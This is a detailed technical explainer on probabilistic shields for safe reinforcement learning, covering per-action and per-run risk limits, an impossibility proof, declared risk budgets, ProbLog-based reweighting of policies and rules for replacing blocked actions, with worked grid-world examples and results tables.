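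The experiment covers a single grid, and the shield's model used the same wind probabilities as the simulation. The experiment shows that a small positive limit can give better results than no shield or a limit of 0, but it does not show that 0.03 would be a good choice elsewhere. If the chance of a gust were 2%, for example, a limit of 0.03 would no longer rule out every move that a single gust could turn into a crash.

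### Choosing the limit and the horizon

The risks do not depend on the limit, so a builder can compute them once and then try several limits. Pranger and Könighofer's software stores the risks for this purpose. A builder can start by listing the risks that occur. In the icy grid, the actions considered above have risks of 0, 0.1 and 0.19. Limits of 0.11 and 0.18 therefore have the same effect on these actions, and a limit of 0.05, like a limit of 0, stops an agent on the dry floor from stepping onto the ice. The builder can then choose a limit by deciding which of these actions the agent should be able to take. If the agent needs the key, the limit has to be at least 0.1, and a builder who finds that risk unacceptable has to change the task or the grid.

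The limit should lie between two of the listed values, not exactly on one. With a limit of 0.1, a rounding error in the computed risk could determine whether the agent may step onto the ice. The limit of 0.05 in the wind experiment has this weakness because it equals the probability of a single gust.

A builder can also change the limit during training. Jansen and colleagues suggest loosening it when the agent stops making progress and restoring it once progress resumes. Könighofer and colleagues (2025) propose tightening it when the agent approaches unsafe regions and loosening it as the agent becomes more skilled. They also note that a learning algorithm's convergence guarantee carries over to a shielded environment only if the shield stays fixed, so changing the limit gives up that guarantee.

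Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure takes. If the agent can always retreat to a place without risk, the builder can instead increase the horizon until xₖ and xₖ₊₁ are equal in every state. A longer horizon won't change the values after that, because each round of the computation depends only on the one before. In the icy grid, the values stop changing after the first round. Checking only the agent's starting cell is not enough, because the risk there can stay at 0 for many rounds if the lava lies at the end of a long belt.

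Finally, the builder has to check how the software counts steps. In Pranger and Könighofer's formula, the action is the first of the h steps. The definition by Könighofer and colleagues (2025) can be read as starting the count after the action, which makes the horizon one step longer. In the icy grid with h = 1, this difference determines whether the shield detects the danger of stepping onto the ice.

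## Limiting the risk of a whole run

Könighofer and colleagues (2025) use a chain of four steps to show how far permitted risks can add up over a run. At each step, the agent chooses between action A, which always takes it safely to the next state, and action B, which takes it there with probability 0.9 and otherwise causes an accident. The designer wants the probability of an accident within the four steps to be at most 0.1.

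B has a risk of 0.1 at every step, because the agent could still choose A from then on. A shield with an action limit of 0.1 therefore allows B every time. Taking B twice gives an accident probability of 0.19, and always taking it gives 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.344, more than three times the intended limit. In the icy grid with an action limit of 0.15, one trip onto the ice and back has a risk of 0.1, but ten trips have a risk of about 0.65.

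Suppose the agent took B at the first step and survived. Könighofer and colleagues consider three ways for the shield to treat B at the second step. It could allow B regardless of the past, allow it only if the agent has not taken it before, or never allow it. They choose the first. They think the second tends to be conservative and hard to compute, and that it blocks actions because of earlier risks that did no harm. The third can leave an agent with no allowed action, even when safe policies exist. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also uses a shield without memory, to keep the computation manageable.

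If the designer has promised that at most one mission in ten will fail, the promise covers the whole mission from its start, and the first B has already used up the risk it allows. Keeping the promise requires a run limit, ν, and a shield that can enforce it. Without such a promise, there is a case for ignoring past risks, because an agent that took B and survived is in the same state as one that took A, and its prospects are equally good.

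### Dividing the limit among the steps

The simplest fix is to give each step its own, smaller action limit, so that the limits add up to at most ν. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield does this. It allows any action whose risk is within that step's limit and otherwise switches to a backup policy trained for safety.

If the backup policy always takes the safest action, the risk of the whole run is at most the lowest risk the agent could achieve from the start plus the sum of all the action limits εₜ. The backup policy's actions do not raise the lowest achievable risk on average. An action that the shield allows at step t leaves that risk at εₜ or less on average, so it adds at most εₜ.

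Goodall and Belardinelli's published theorem leaves out the first part of this sum. It requires only that the lowest risk at the start be below ν, which is not enough. Suppose ν is 0.1 and a run has two steps, each with a limit of 0.05. If the first step has an unavoidable risk of 0.09, the backup policy takes over but can't reduce it. At the second step, the shield allows an action with a risk of 0.04. The total is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.04, or about 0.126. A builder should subtract the unavoidable risk from ν first and divide only what remains.

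Goodall and Belardinelli point out that equal shares are safe but often too strict. In the four-step chain, each step would get 0.025, so the shield would never allow B, even though taking it once is acceptable. For runs of unlimited length, the shares have to shrink over time. One series they suggest, εₜ = 6ν/(π²(t + 1)²) with t counted from 0, gives 61% of ν to the first step and 0.6% to the tenth, whether or not the agent benefits from taking risks early.

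Goodall and Belardinelli therefore describe a budget that the shield updates during the run. After each step the agent survives, the shield subtracts only the immediate risk of an accident and divides the remainder by the probability of surviving that step. If the budget is b and the immediate risk is p, the new budget is (b − p)/(1 − p). In the chain, A leaves a budget of 0.1 unchanged and B reduces it to 0, so the agent can take B once, at any step.

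This update can still let the total risk exceed the limit if an accident comes later than the action that caused it. Suppose an action puts the agent on a conveyor belt into lava with probability 0.1, and otherwise takes it to a cell where B is available. The immediate risk is 0 because there is no lava on the belt, so the shield subtracts nothing. An agent that misses the belt can then use the full 0.1 on B, which makes the total risk 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. To avoid this, the shield has to account for the runs that end up on the belt, even during a run that does not.

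### Why no shield can have both guarantees

Heck and colleagues (2026) prove that this difficulty has no perfect solution. They call a policy safe if it reaches an unsafe state with probability at most ν when it acts without a shield, and they define two guarantees:

- **Strong safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the policy and the shield together reach an unsafe state with probability at most ν.
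- **Strong permissiveness:** the shield leaves every safe policy entirely unchanged.

If ν is 0, the shield computed from the winning region has both properties. But for every ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment with only five states in which no shield has both.

Take ν = 0.5. From the start, the agent's only action takes it to a west cell or an east cell, each with probability 0.5. In either cell, it can step onto safe ground or into lava, and the run then ends. The five states are the start, the two cells, the safe ground and the lava. Leaving aside policies that choose at random, there are four possibilities:

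| Choice in the west cell | Choice in the east cell | Probability of lava | Safe policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ground | ground | 0 | yes |
| lava | ground | 0.5 | yes |
| ground | lava | 0.5 | yes |
| lava | lava | 1 | no |

Suppose a shield had both guarantees and the agent followed the last policy. In the west cell, the agent would propose moving into the lava, and the shield would either change this choice or allow it.

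If the shield changes the agent's choice, it also changes the choice of an agent with the second policy, because that agent has done exactly the same things up to this point. But the second policy is safe, so the shield is not strongly permissive.

If the shield does not change the choice, it has to change the last policy's choice in the east cell, since otherwise the agent would always end in lava. But an agent following the third policy behaves identically on the way to the east cell, so the shield changes its choice there too. The third policy is also safe, so the shield is again not strongly permissive. The assumption is therefore false in both cases.

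The same argument works for other values of the limit ν if the first move can also end the run. Let x be the smaller of ν/2 and (1 − ν)/2. The first move leads to each of the two cells with probability x, straight into lava with probability ν − x, and otherwise to safe ground. The total probability of entering lava is then exactly ν if the agent chooses lava in one cell, and ν + x if it does so in both.

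The obstacle is missing information, so more computing time or a better memory would not remove it. A shield observes only one path through the environment, but the probability of an accident also depends on what the policy would have done on all the other paths, which the shield cannot determine from the current run. When ν is 0, this doesn't matter, because a policy is safe only if it avoids lava on every path, and the shield can check each path separately.

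### Spending a budget or earning one

A shield that enforces a run limit has to make an assumption about how the agent acts on paths the shield does not observe. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the agent acts as safely as possible on those paths, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes it acts as dangerously as possible.

The optimistic shield starts with a budget equal to ν minus the lowest risk achievable from the start. Each choice costs

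(probability of reaching this point) × (risk of the choice − lowest risk available here).

The first factor is the probability of the path so far, including any random choices the agent made. The shield allows a choice if the total risk stays within the limit, and otherwise permits only the safest actions.

In the four-step chain with a run limit of 0.2, the lowest achievable risk is 0, so the budget is 0.2. If the agent proposes B every time, the costs are:

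| Step | Cost of B | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.1 | allow |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.19 | allow |
| 3 | 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081 | 0.271 | replace with A |
| 4 | 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081 | 0.271 | replace with A |

The agent takes B twice, and its risk over the whole run is 0.19.

The pessimistic shield works in the opposite direction, starting from the most dangerous policy in the chain, which has a risk of 0.344. The agent must lower this worst-case risk by at least 0.144 before it may take any risk. Choosing A at the first step lowers it to 0.271, and choosing A again lowers it to 0.19. The total reduction is about 0.154, so the shield allows everything from then on, because even two uses of B would keep the run within the limit. If the agent proposes B at the first step, it has not yet lowered the worst-case risk, so the shield replaces B with A.

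In the chain, both shields keep the risk below 0.2, because there is only one path without an accident. In the environment with two cells, however, the optimistic shield allows the step into lava in the west cell, counting it as a risk of 0.5, which is the full limit. In a run that leads east, it allows the same step and counts the same risk. An agent that chooses lava in both cells therefore always dies, and the shield never intervenes. The pessimistic shield blocks lava in both cells, so the agent never dies, but it also cannot take any of the risk that the designer was willing to accept.

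The optimistic shield is strongly permissive but only weakly safe, which means the choices it allows on any one path could belong to a safe policy. The pessimistic shield is strongly safe but only weakly permissive, which means it changes a choice only if the agent's behaviour so far is consistent with some unsafe policy.

### Shields that use up the whole limit

A builder who needs strong safety can do better than the pessimistic shield. Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it is strongly safe and no strongly safe shield allows the same policies and at least one more. In the environment with two cells, one saturated shield allows lava in the west cell only, and another allows it in the east cell only. There are also shields in between, which let the agent choose lava with probability up to p in the west and up to 1 − p in the east. (The formula in the paper limits the safe action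 in the second cell, evidently by mistake.)

If some policy can meet a run limit, the environment has at least one saturated shield for that limit. It may have many, and in the example none is more permissive than the others, because each allows policies that the rest block. With a positive run limit, the model no longer determines a unique most permissive shield, so someone has to decide where the agent may take risks.

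Heck and colleagues let the agent's own behaviour decide this. Their offline construction uses recorded runs, and works as follows:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next recorded choice, together with the path that led to it, and add both to what the shield allows.
3. Compute the highest accident probability that any policy could now reach under the shield.
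4. Keep the addition if this probability is at most ν, and otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no recorded choices remain.

If the first record for the two cells shows lava in the west, the shield accepts it, and the highest accident probability rises to 0.5. If the next record shows lava in the east, accepting it would raise the probability to 1, so the shield rejects it. With the records in the opposite order, the shield would accept only the record with lava in the east. An unimportant risk early in the list can therefore use up the budget for a useful one later. For the choices it has processed, the finished shield makes the same decisions as some saturated shield.

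The online construction needs no prior recordings. It starts with the same cautious shield, records the choices the agent proposes during each episode, and adds them by the same procedure after the episode. The shield therefore blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, but may allow it from the next episode on.

Updating the shield only between episodes keeps the agent's path from determining which shield it gets, because the shield is fixed before the first move. Suppose the shield instead checked and added each choice immediately. In a run that leads to the west cell, the agent proposes lava. The shield calculates that allowing this would give a highest accident probability of 0.5, and lets the agent proceed. In a run that leads to the east cell, the shield has not checked the choice in the west cell, so it makes the same calculation and allows lava there too. The agent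 dies in both cases, even though either updated shield would be safe if used from the start of a run.

The guarantee covers each episode separately, so risk accumulates over training. With a run limit of ν = 0.05, an agent that uses the full limit has at least one accident in 100 episodes with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If accidents during training matter, the builder should account for the number of episodes when choosing ν.

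### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested their shields in four environments: the slippery corridor, the two delivery-drone grids of 13×8 and 21×15 cells, and the power-management problem, where a system should serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. The larger drone model has about 87,000 states. In each environment, they used an agent that ignored safety, one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that chose at random. With three run limits for each environment, this made 36 combinations.

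The additive shield, which limits how much riskier an action may be than the safest one, exceeded the run limit in 12 of the 36 cases. In the power-management problem, it allowed every action taken by the agent that ignored safety, so the accident probability stayed at 47.9% even with a run limit of 1%.

The following results are for the safety-ignoring agent with a run limit of 20%. Each cell for a shield gives the accident probability, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed:

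| Environment | Accidents without shield | Worst-case shield | Additive shield | Offline construction | Online construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 0%; 2% | 12.5%; 73.5% | 12.5%; 96.8% | 12.5%; 93.6% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%; 77.1% | 47.9%; 100% | 9.7%; 90.8% | 6.2%; 87.0% |
| Drone, 13×8 | 24.0% | 0%; 20.7% | 24.0%; 100% | 20.0%; 65.6% | 16.0%; 53.8% |
| Drone, 21×15 | 91.2% | 0%; 16.0% | 13.9%; 91.5% | 20.0%; 74.3% | 19.7%; 73.3% |

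The constructed shields stayed within the limit everywhere and allowed far more of the agent's choices than the worst-case shield. In the larger drone grid, the additive shield allowed even more choices than the constructed shields and still led to fewer accidents. However, its design did not guarantee this, and the same type of shield broke the limit in the smaller grid. Strong safety can also restrict an agent unnecessarily. In the corridor, the agent met the limit without any shield, yet the offline construction still blocked about 3% of its choices.

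The other two designs were less useful. The pessimistic shield allowed almost the same share of choices as the worst-case shield. The optimistic shield barely restrained the random agent in the corridor, which fell into the pit in about 73% of runs with or without it, even with a limit of 5%. A random agent spreads its risk over many improbable paths, and each one uses little of the budget.

The constructed shields, which learn about particular histories, also handle random behaviour poorly. In the smaller drone grid, the offline construction allowed the random agent 72.2% of its choices, no more than the worst-case shield did, probably because the agent rarely repeats a history exactly. Heck and colleagues also tried a version without memory, which makes one decision for each state regardless of the path that led there. With a run limit of 20%, it allowed 81.2% of the random agent's choices,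 with an accident probability of 2.7%. For the safety-ignoring agent in the same grid, however, it allowed 23.9% of choices instead of 65.6%. A shield without memory can be strongly safe, but its decisions have to allow for an agent that repeats every permitted risk as often as it can.

The offline shields in the experiments used a million recorded steps, though 40,000 were usually enough to come close to the final share of allowed choices. Looking up a decision takes longer than with a worst-case shield because the program has to solve a small optimisation problem each time. On one processor core, including the simulation, the worst-case shield handled 2,200 to 2,900 decisions per second and the online construction 700 to 1,800. The online construction slows down as episodes get longer. In the smaller drone grid, it slowed from 2,200 decisions per second with episodes of 10 steps to 300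 with episodes of 200. The constructed shields used up to about 430 megabytes of additional memory, compared with at most 14 for the simpler ones.

### Having the agent declare its risks in advance

The impossibility proof assumes that the shield has information only about what the agent has done so far. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) drops this assumption by requiring the agent to make commitments about paths that the run may never take.

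The shield adds a number to the agent's state, called a safety level, which works as a risk budget and starts at ν. With every action, the agent also declares what its budget will be in each possible next state. The shield checks that the average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each next state, does not exceed the current budget, and that the budget for each state is at least the lowest risk achievable from that state.

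An unsafe state has a risk of 1, so the agent must declare a budget of 1 for it. Since the average budget never rises during a run, the probability of reaching an unsafe state cannot exceed the initial budget ν. This also solves the conveyor belt problem. The agent must reserve a budget of 1 for the 10% of runs that land on the belt, which uses up the whole initial budget of 0.1 and leaves nothing for B in the other runs.

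In the environment with two cells, an agent whose policy is to choose lava only in the west declares 1 for the west cell and 0 for the east. The average is 0.5, so the shield accepts. An agent whose policy is to choose lava in both cells must declare 1 for both, and the shield refuses before the first move. The declarations supply the information that the proof showed was missing. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to models with uncertain probabilities and proves that the shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe one. This does not contradict Heck and colleagues, because the agent now has to give the shield more than its next action.

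The declarations make learning harder, since the agent has to choose a number for every possible next state as well as an action. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2025) tested their shield on a data-streaming task, *Pac-Man* and four grids with bombs or lava. The lava grids had 20×20 cells, a slip probability of 0.04 and a run limit of 0.01. In them, the shielded agent had to find a bridge or a way around the lava, and it took much longer to learn than an unshielded agent, which took the direct route. But the shielded agent met the limit throughout training in every environment, and in all four grids it reached the highest possible reward or came close. Two standard methods for constrained MDPs also appeared to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good reward in every environment.

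Goodall and Belardinelli, who helped develop this shield, later compared it with their simpler method of step-by-step limits. Both methods knew the exact transition probabilities:

| Environment | Required safety | Step limits: safety; return | Declared budgets: safety; return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data streaming | 0.96 | 0.951; −21.4 | 0.990; −26.0 |
| Bridge over lava | 0.95 | 1.000; 1.00 | 0.978; 0.93 |
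| Coloured zones with bombs, 15×15 | 0.99 | 0.997; 26.3 | 0.985; 19.0 |
| Small *Pac-Man* | 0.99 | 0.997; 0.995 | 0.993; 0.966 |

Safety here is measured as the share of runs without a violation. Each method fell short of the safety requirement in one environment, by no more than the reported margin of error. The step limits gave the higher return in all four environments, although in theory only the declared budgets allow the best safe policy. Goodall and Belardinelli explain that the larger set of choices under declared budgets is difficult to learn and grows with the number of actions and possible next states.

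## Reweighting actions when the sensors are uncertain

The risk limits described so far assume that the shield knows where the agent and the hazards are, and that only the outcome of a move is uncertain. An agent that has to recognise lava in an image may have only a reading such as "lava to the right, with probability 0.9". A shield that demands proof would block every cell with a reading above zero. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, proposed using the readings to change how often the agent takes each action. Their shield multiplies the policy's probability for an action by the probability that the action is safe, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

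π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / Σ π(b | s) · P(safe | s, b)

Here π(a | s) is the policy's probability of choosing action a in state s, π⁺ is the new policy, and the sum covers every available action b. The agent then draws its action from π⁺. Yang and colleagues call this a shield, although it rules out an action completely only if the action is certain to be unsafe.

Debot, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the formula with an agent that may have lava on both sides:

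| Action | Policy | Chance of lava | Chance of being safe | Product | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| right | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| up | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| down | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

The products add up to 0.36, and dividing each by 0.36 gives the last column. The agent steps into lava with probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.64 under the original policy and about 0.20 under the new one. Since "down" is free of risk, a shield that blocked the other moves would have reduced the probability to zero. Over ten independent choices like this one, an agent following the new policy would enter lava at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

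### A shield in four lines

Yang and colleagues write the safety rules in ProbLog, a programming language that combines logical rules with probabilities. The lava example needs four lines:

```
0.1::act(left); 0.7::act(right); 0.0::act(up); 0.2::act(down).
0.1::lava(left). 0.9::lava(right). 0.0::lava(up). 0.0::lava(down).
unsafe :- act(D), lava(D).
safe :- \+ unsafe.
```

- Line 1 holds the policy. The semicolons mean that the agent takes exactly one of the four actions.
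- Line 2 holds the sensor readings. ProbLog treats them as independent facts, so there may be lava on both sides, on one side or on neither.
- Line 3 is the safety rule. The sign `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and D stands for any direction. The situation is unsafe if the agent moves in a direction that holds lava.
- Line 4 defines "safe" as "not unsafe".

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, neural networks supply the numbers in the first two lines at every step, while the builder writes the rules once.

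To answer a query, ProbLog adds up the probabilities of the situations in which the answer is true. For example, the situation in which the agent moves left and there is lava only on the right has probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. The probabilities of the safe situations add up to 0.36, the number used to rescale the table. Querying the probability of `act(left)` given `safe` returns 0.25, its value in the new policy.

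Rules can also have probabilities. In a driving example by Yang and colleagues, accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. If the sensor gives a probability of 0.8 that there is an obstacle ahead, accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. The same kind of rule can describe slippery floors in a grid world.

Because of line 4, an action that no rule mentions counts as safe, as it does under the lenient standard for knowledge bases.

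### How much safer the new policy is

Yang and colleagues prove that the new policy is at least as safe as the old one in every state. Let q be the probability that an action is safe. The old policy's probability of acting safely is the average of q, weighted by how often that policy chooses each action. The new policy's probability is the average of q² divided by the average of q, with the same weights. This is at least as high as the old probability because the average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average.

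By the same calculation, the improvement equals the variance of q divided by its average. In the lava example, this is 0.1584 / 0.36 = 0.44, so the probability of a safe step rises from 0.36 to 0.80. If the policy strongly prefers one action, the variance is small and the shield changes little. For example, if the policy chooses "right" with probability 0.99 and "down" with probability 0.01, the chance of entering lava falls only from 89% to 82%.

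If all actions are equally risky, shielding does not change the policy. This case is an exception to the claim by Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, that shielding makes a policy strictly safer whenever the policy violates the rules. They correctly note that the method does not guarantee safety at each step.

The proof also assumes that the sensor readings are correct probabilities. If cells with a reading of 0.1 actually hold lava half the time, the new policy in the example leads the agent into lava with probability 0.30 instead of 0.20. A builder should therefore check that the readings match observed frequencies, which high accuracy alone does not guarantee.

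### Why the formula suits gradient-based learning

Many agents use a neural network as their policy and learn by policy gradients. After each batch of experience, the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters slightly in the direction that raises the expected return. To find this direction, it calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the action probabilities. The reweighting formula uses only multiplication, addition and division, so the algorithm can calculate this effect through the shield and improve π⁺, the policy the agent actually follows.

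When a shield rejects actions until the policy proposes a safe one, the agent follows the filtered policy, but the learning algorithm may update the original policy as if no filter existed. Yang and colleagues warn that such an agent may never learn the best safe policy. A shield can block actions without causing this problem if the learner receives the allowed actions as a mask, because the learner can then update the policy it follows.

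Yang and colleagues add a safety loss, −log P(safe | s), calculated for the new policy and multiplied by a weight α. In the lava example, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, and it would be zero if the policy were completely safe. Reducing the loss shifts probability away from "right", so the agent can learn from the rules to avoid that move even if it never tries it.

### A hard filter when the sensors are perfect

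If every sensor reading is correct and equal to 0 or 1, the formula becomes an ordinary filter that removes the unsafe actions and keeps the relative probabilities of the others. Chatterji and Acar prove this for rules of the form "this action is unsafe if that hazard is present". Once the action and the readings are fixed, nothing in the program is uncertain, so each action is safe with probability 0 or 1.

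Suppose perfect sensors show lava on the right but not on the left. The products for left, right and down are then 0.1, 0 and 0.2, and the new probabilities are 1/3, 0 and 2/3, so the agent cannot step into the lava.

The result does not cover rules that include their own probabilities, such as the 0.9 in the crash rule. Like any one-step check, a filter based on the next cell misses traps such as the conveyor belts. If every action is certainly unsafe, the products add up to zero and the formula is undefined, so the builder has to provide a separate fallback.

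### The first experiments, in 2023

Yang and colleagues tested their method in three games, each with an easier and a harder version. In *Stars*, the agent collects stars in a 15×15 grid with fixed fires. In their *Pac-Man*, the fires move, and in *Car Racing*, a car has to stay off the grass. Every agent trained for 600,000 steps, and the results are averages over five runs.

The sensors were neural networks with an accuracy above 99%. The blocking shield used for comparison rounded each reading to 0 or 1, so it treated a 40% chance of fire as no fire. The table gives the number of violations during training, scaled so that lower is better:

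| Game | No shield | Blocking | Reweighting alone | Reweighting and safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stars*, reliable moves | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| *Stars*, unreliable moves | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| *Pac-Man*, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| *Pac-Man*, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| *Car Racing*, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| *Car Racing*, curlier track | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

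The full method had fewer violations than blocking in five of the six rows. Its average was 0.33, compared with 0.55 for blocking, and its average return was slightly higher. Much of the difference comes from *Car Racing*, where the rules ignored the car's momentum.

Across the four grid versions, violations averaged 0.53 with reweighting alone and 0.50 with blocking, so reweighting alone was no safer. Adding the safety loss made it safer in *Stars*, but the loss needed tuning. In the version of *Stars* with reliable moves, raising α from 1 to 5 increased violations from 0.01 to 0.50 and reduced the scaled return from 0.74 to 0.17.

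Yang and colleagues conclude that rounding noisy readings harms safety, but their results give little support for this. With perfect sensors, the blocking shield averaged 0.58 violations, slightly more than with noisy ones. At this level of sensor accuracy, noise was evidently not the main cause of accidents.

### Four rooms in MiniHack

Debot and colleagues built their shields in MiniHack, a toolkit for making small levels based on the dungeon game *NetHack*. In each of their four environments, the agent has to reach a staircase:

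| Environment | Design | Purpose of the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff | a lava cliff lies beside the route | keep the agent out of the lava and speed up learning |
| Key Room | the key, door, start and goal change places in every episode | steer the agent to the key before the door |
| Monster Room | monsters appear at random and chase the agent | help the agent avoid them |
| Lava Lake | the floor is slippery and the lava is placed at random | reduce the danger from slips |

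They compared shielded agents with agents that learned about safety from the reward. They report that the shield made training safer and faster and helped agents cope with changed environments, but they publish no success rates or death counts. On their project page, *NeSy MiniHack*, they write that shielded agents died significantly less often during training, but they give no figures there either.

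All four environments used perfect sensors, so they do not test the method on the uncertain readings Yang and colleagues designed it for. In Cliff, the shield should work as a hard filter. Debot and colleagues write that users can add lava or monsters after training and the shield will still guarantee the agent's safety. This is plausible if the lava is fixed and the agent's moves are reliable, but not if floors are slippery or monsters chase the agent.

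### Looking further ahead

A ProbLog shield can consider several steps, but the calculation soon becomes expensive. The software first translates the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications, which it can reuse in every state. Yang and colleagues note that the circuit's size generally grows exponentially with the program. They measured the cost in *Pac-Man*:

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Time per evaluation | Violations |
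|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | not measured |

The second step improved safety the most, while a fourth would have made training impractical. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning With Sequential Guarantees* (2024) proposes approximating the exact calculation with random samples, using the models from *Relational Neurosymbolic Markov Models* (De Smet, Venturato and colleagues, 2024).

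The most recent alternative, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026), lets the agent choose among options, which are whole manoeuvres such as "go left to the next crossing". A neural network learns from experience how likely each option is to be safe from beginning to end, and the shield applies the reweighting formula to options instead of single moves. An option of ten steps, each safe with probability 0.99, is safe with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

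They tested this on two city grids with noise-free sensors, averaging over ten runs. On a 23×23 map, the agent had to repeat its previous move with probability 0.3, so it could run into pedestrians even if it tried to stop. Compared with the one-step shield, shielding options reduced violations by 75% if the network learned during the agent's training, and by 98% if it had learned beforehand. The 98% figure excludes any violations that occurred while the network was collecting its own experience. On a 43×43 map, the agent with the one-step shield had few violations but never learned to reach the goal.

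### Degrees of truth

An earlier way to soften logical rules was to give sentences degrees of truth. *Reinforcement Learning with External Knowledge by using Logical Neural Networks* (2021) assigns each sentence a lower and an upper bound between 0 and 1. Suppose the rules imply that the agent should not go west, which sets the upper bound of "go west" to 0. If the agent proposes that move, the lower bound becomes 1. The contradiction is measured by how far the lower bound exceeds the upper one, which here is 1.

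If the contradiction is too large, the shield rejects the action and the learner chooses another. The printed condition reverses the comparison, so it would accept exactly the actions it should reject. A second version, called a guide, is closer to reweighting because it multiplies the learner's value for each action by a score based on the rules. In a text game about finding a coin, agents with either version learned faster than an unshielded agent, and the agent with the guide learned fastest. However, the game tested efficiency more than safety, since the rules mainly kept the agent from revisiting rooms.

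A hazard's probability is easier to check than its degree of truth, because only the probability implies how often the hazard should be present. If a sensor gives lava a probability of 0.9 in each of a hundred cells, about ninety of them should contain lava.

### Choosing between reweighting and blocking

Blocking is better when a single accident is unacceptable and a safe action is always available. Reweighting is more useful when the agent can survive some accidents, the sensor's probabilities are reliable, and a strict limit would often leave the agent with no permitted action.

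Reweighting lets the agent continue after a false alarm, but it also lets the agent enter real hazards. Suppose the only corridor to the goal is clear, but the sensor gives a 0.6 probability of lava. A shield that blocks any move with a lava probability above 0.5 will never let the agent through. If the policy chooses "forward" with probability 0.9 and a safe step back with probability 0.1, reweighting lowers the probability of "forward" only to 0.78, so the agent can still reach the goal. But if 60% of corridors with this reading contain lava, the agent steps into it with probability 0.78 × 0.6, or about 47%.

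A builder can also combine the two methods by blocking every action whose risk exceeds a limit and reweighting the rest. In the original lava example, a limit of 0.15 blocks "right". Reweighting then gives "left" a probability of 0.31 and "down" a probability of 0.69. The chance of entering lava is about 3%, compared with 20% for reweighting alone.

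## Choosing what replaces a blocked action

With a pre-shield or a reweighted policy, the executed action still comes from the agent's own policy. A post-shield that blocks an action has to replace it, using a rule written by the shield's builder. Any rule that picks from the allowed actions preserves a worst-case shield's guarantee, but the rules differ in how well they let the agent perform its task and in how much information the shield needs.

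### Six rules for one blocked move

Take the lava grid again, with the agent in column 2, row 2, lava to the east and the goal beyond it. Add a "stay" action, a wall to the south, a slightly slippery floor and an action limit of 0.05. While exploring at random, the agent proposes "east", and the shield blocks it. Three safe alternatives remain:

| Action | Risk | Agent's estimate of the return |
|---|---|---|
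| north | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| stay | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| west | 0.01 | 0.77 |

"North" has the highest value because the shortest way round the lava begins there. Six common rules give these replacements:

| Rule | Replacement | What the shield needs |
|---|---|---|
| a fixed action, here "stay" | stay | an action that is safe everywhere |
| the least risk | west | the risk of every action |
| the highest value | north | the agent's value estimates |
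| the next on the agent's list "east, north, stay" | north | a ranked list from the agent |
| a random safe action | each with probability 1/3 | the set of safe actions |
| a backup controller trained only for safety | west | a second policy |

Pranger and Könighofer leave this choice to the user of their software and suggest the first three rules. They note that the highest-value rule disturbs the learned policy least. This rule suits Q-learning, where the shield can take the best allowed action from the table of values, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

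If the agent gives the shield a ranked list of actions, it can achieve much the same without giving the shield access to the values. In the design by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield executes the first safe action on the list and chooses one outside it only if every listed action is unsafe. In their 15×9 grid, the only agent to find the best path listed three actions and received no penalty for unsafe ones. Agents that listed a single action learned a worse path. The longer list also let the agent update more values per step, so better replacements may explain only part of the difference.

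Könighofer and colleagues (2025) also suggest replacing the blocked action with a similar one. This works well for steering angles, but in a grid it is unclear which move resembles "east". If similarity is measured by where the agent ends up, the closest move is "stay", which leaves the agent one cell from its intended target, while "north" and "west" leave it two cells away.

Random replacement needs no values or rankings. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it spreads exploration evenly over the safe actions but makes less use of what the agent already knows. A backup controller narrows exploration because the agent sees the same few replacements repeatedly. But when there is too little time to work out the whole set of safe actions, a controller already proved safe may be the only feasible option.

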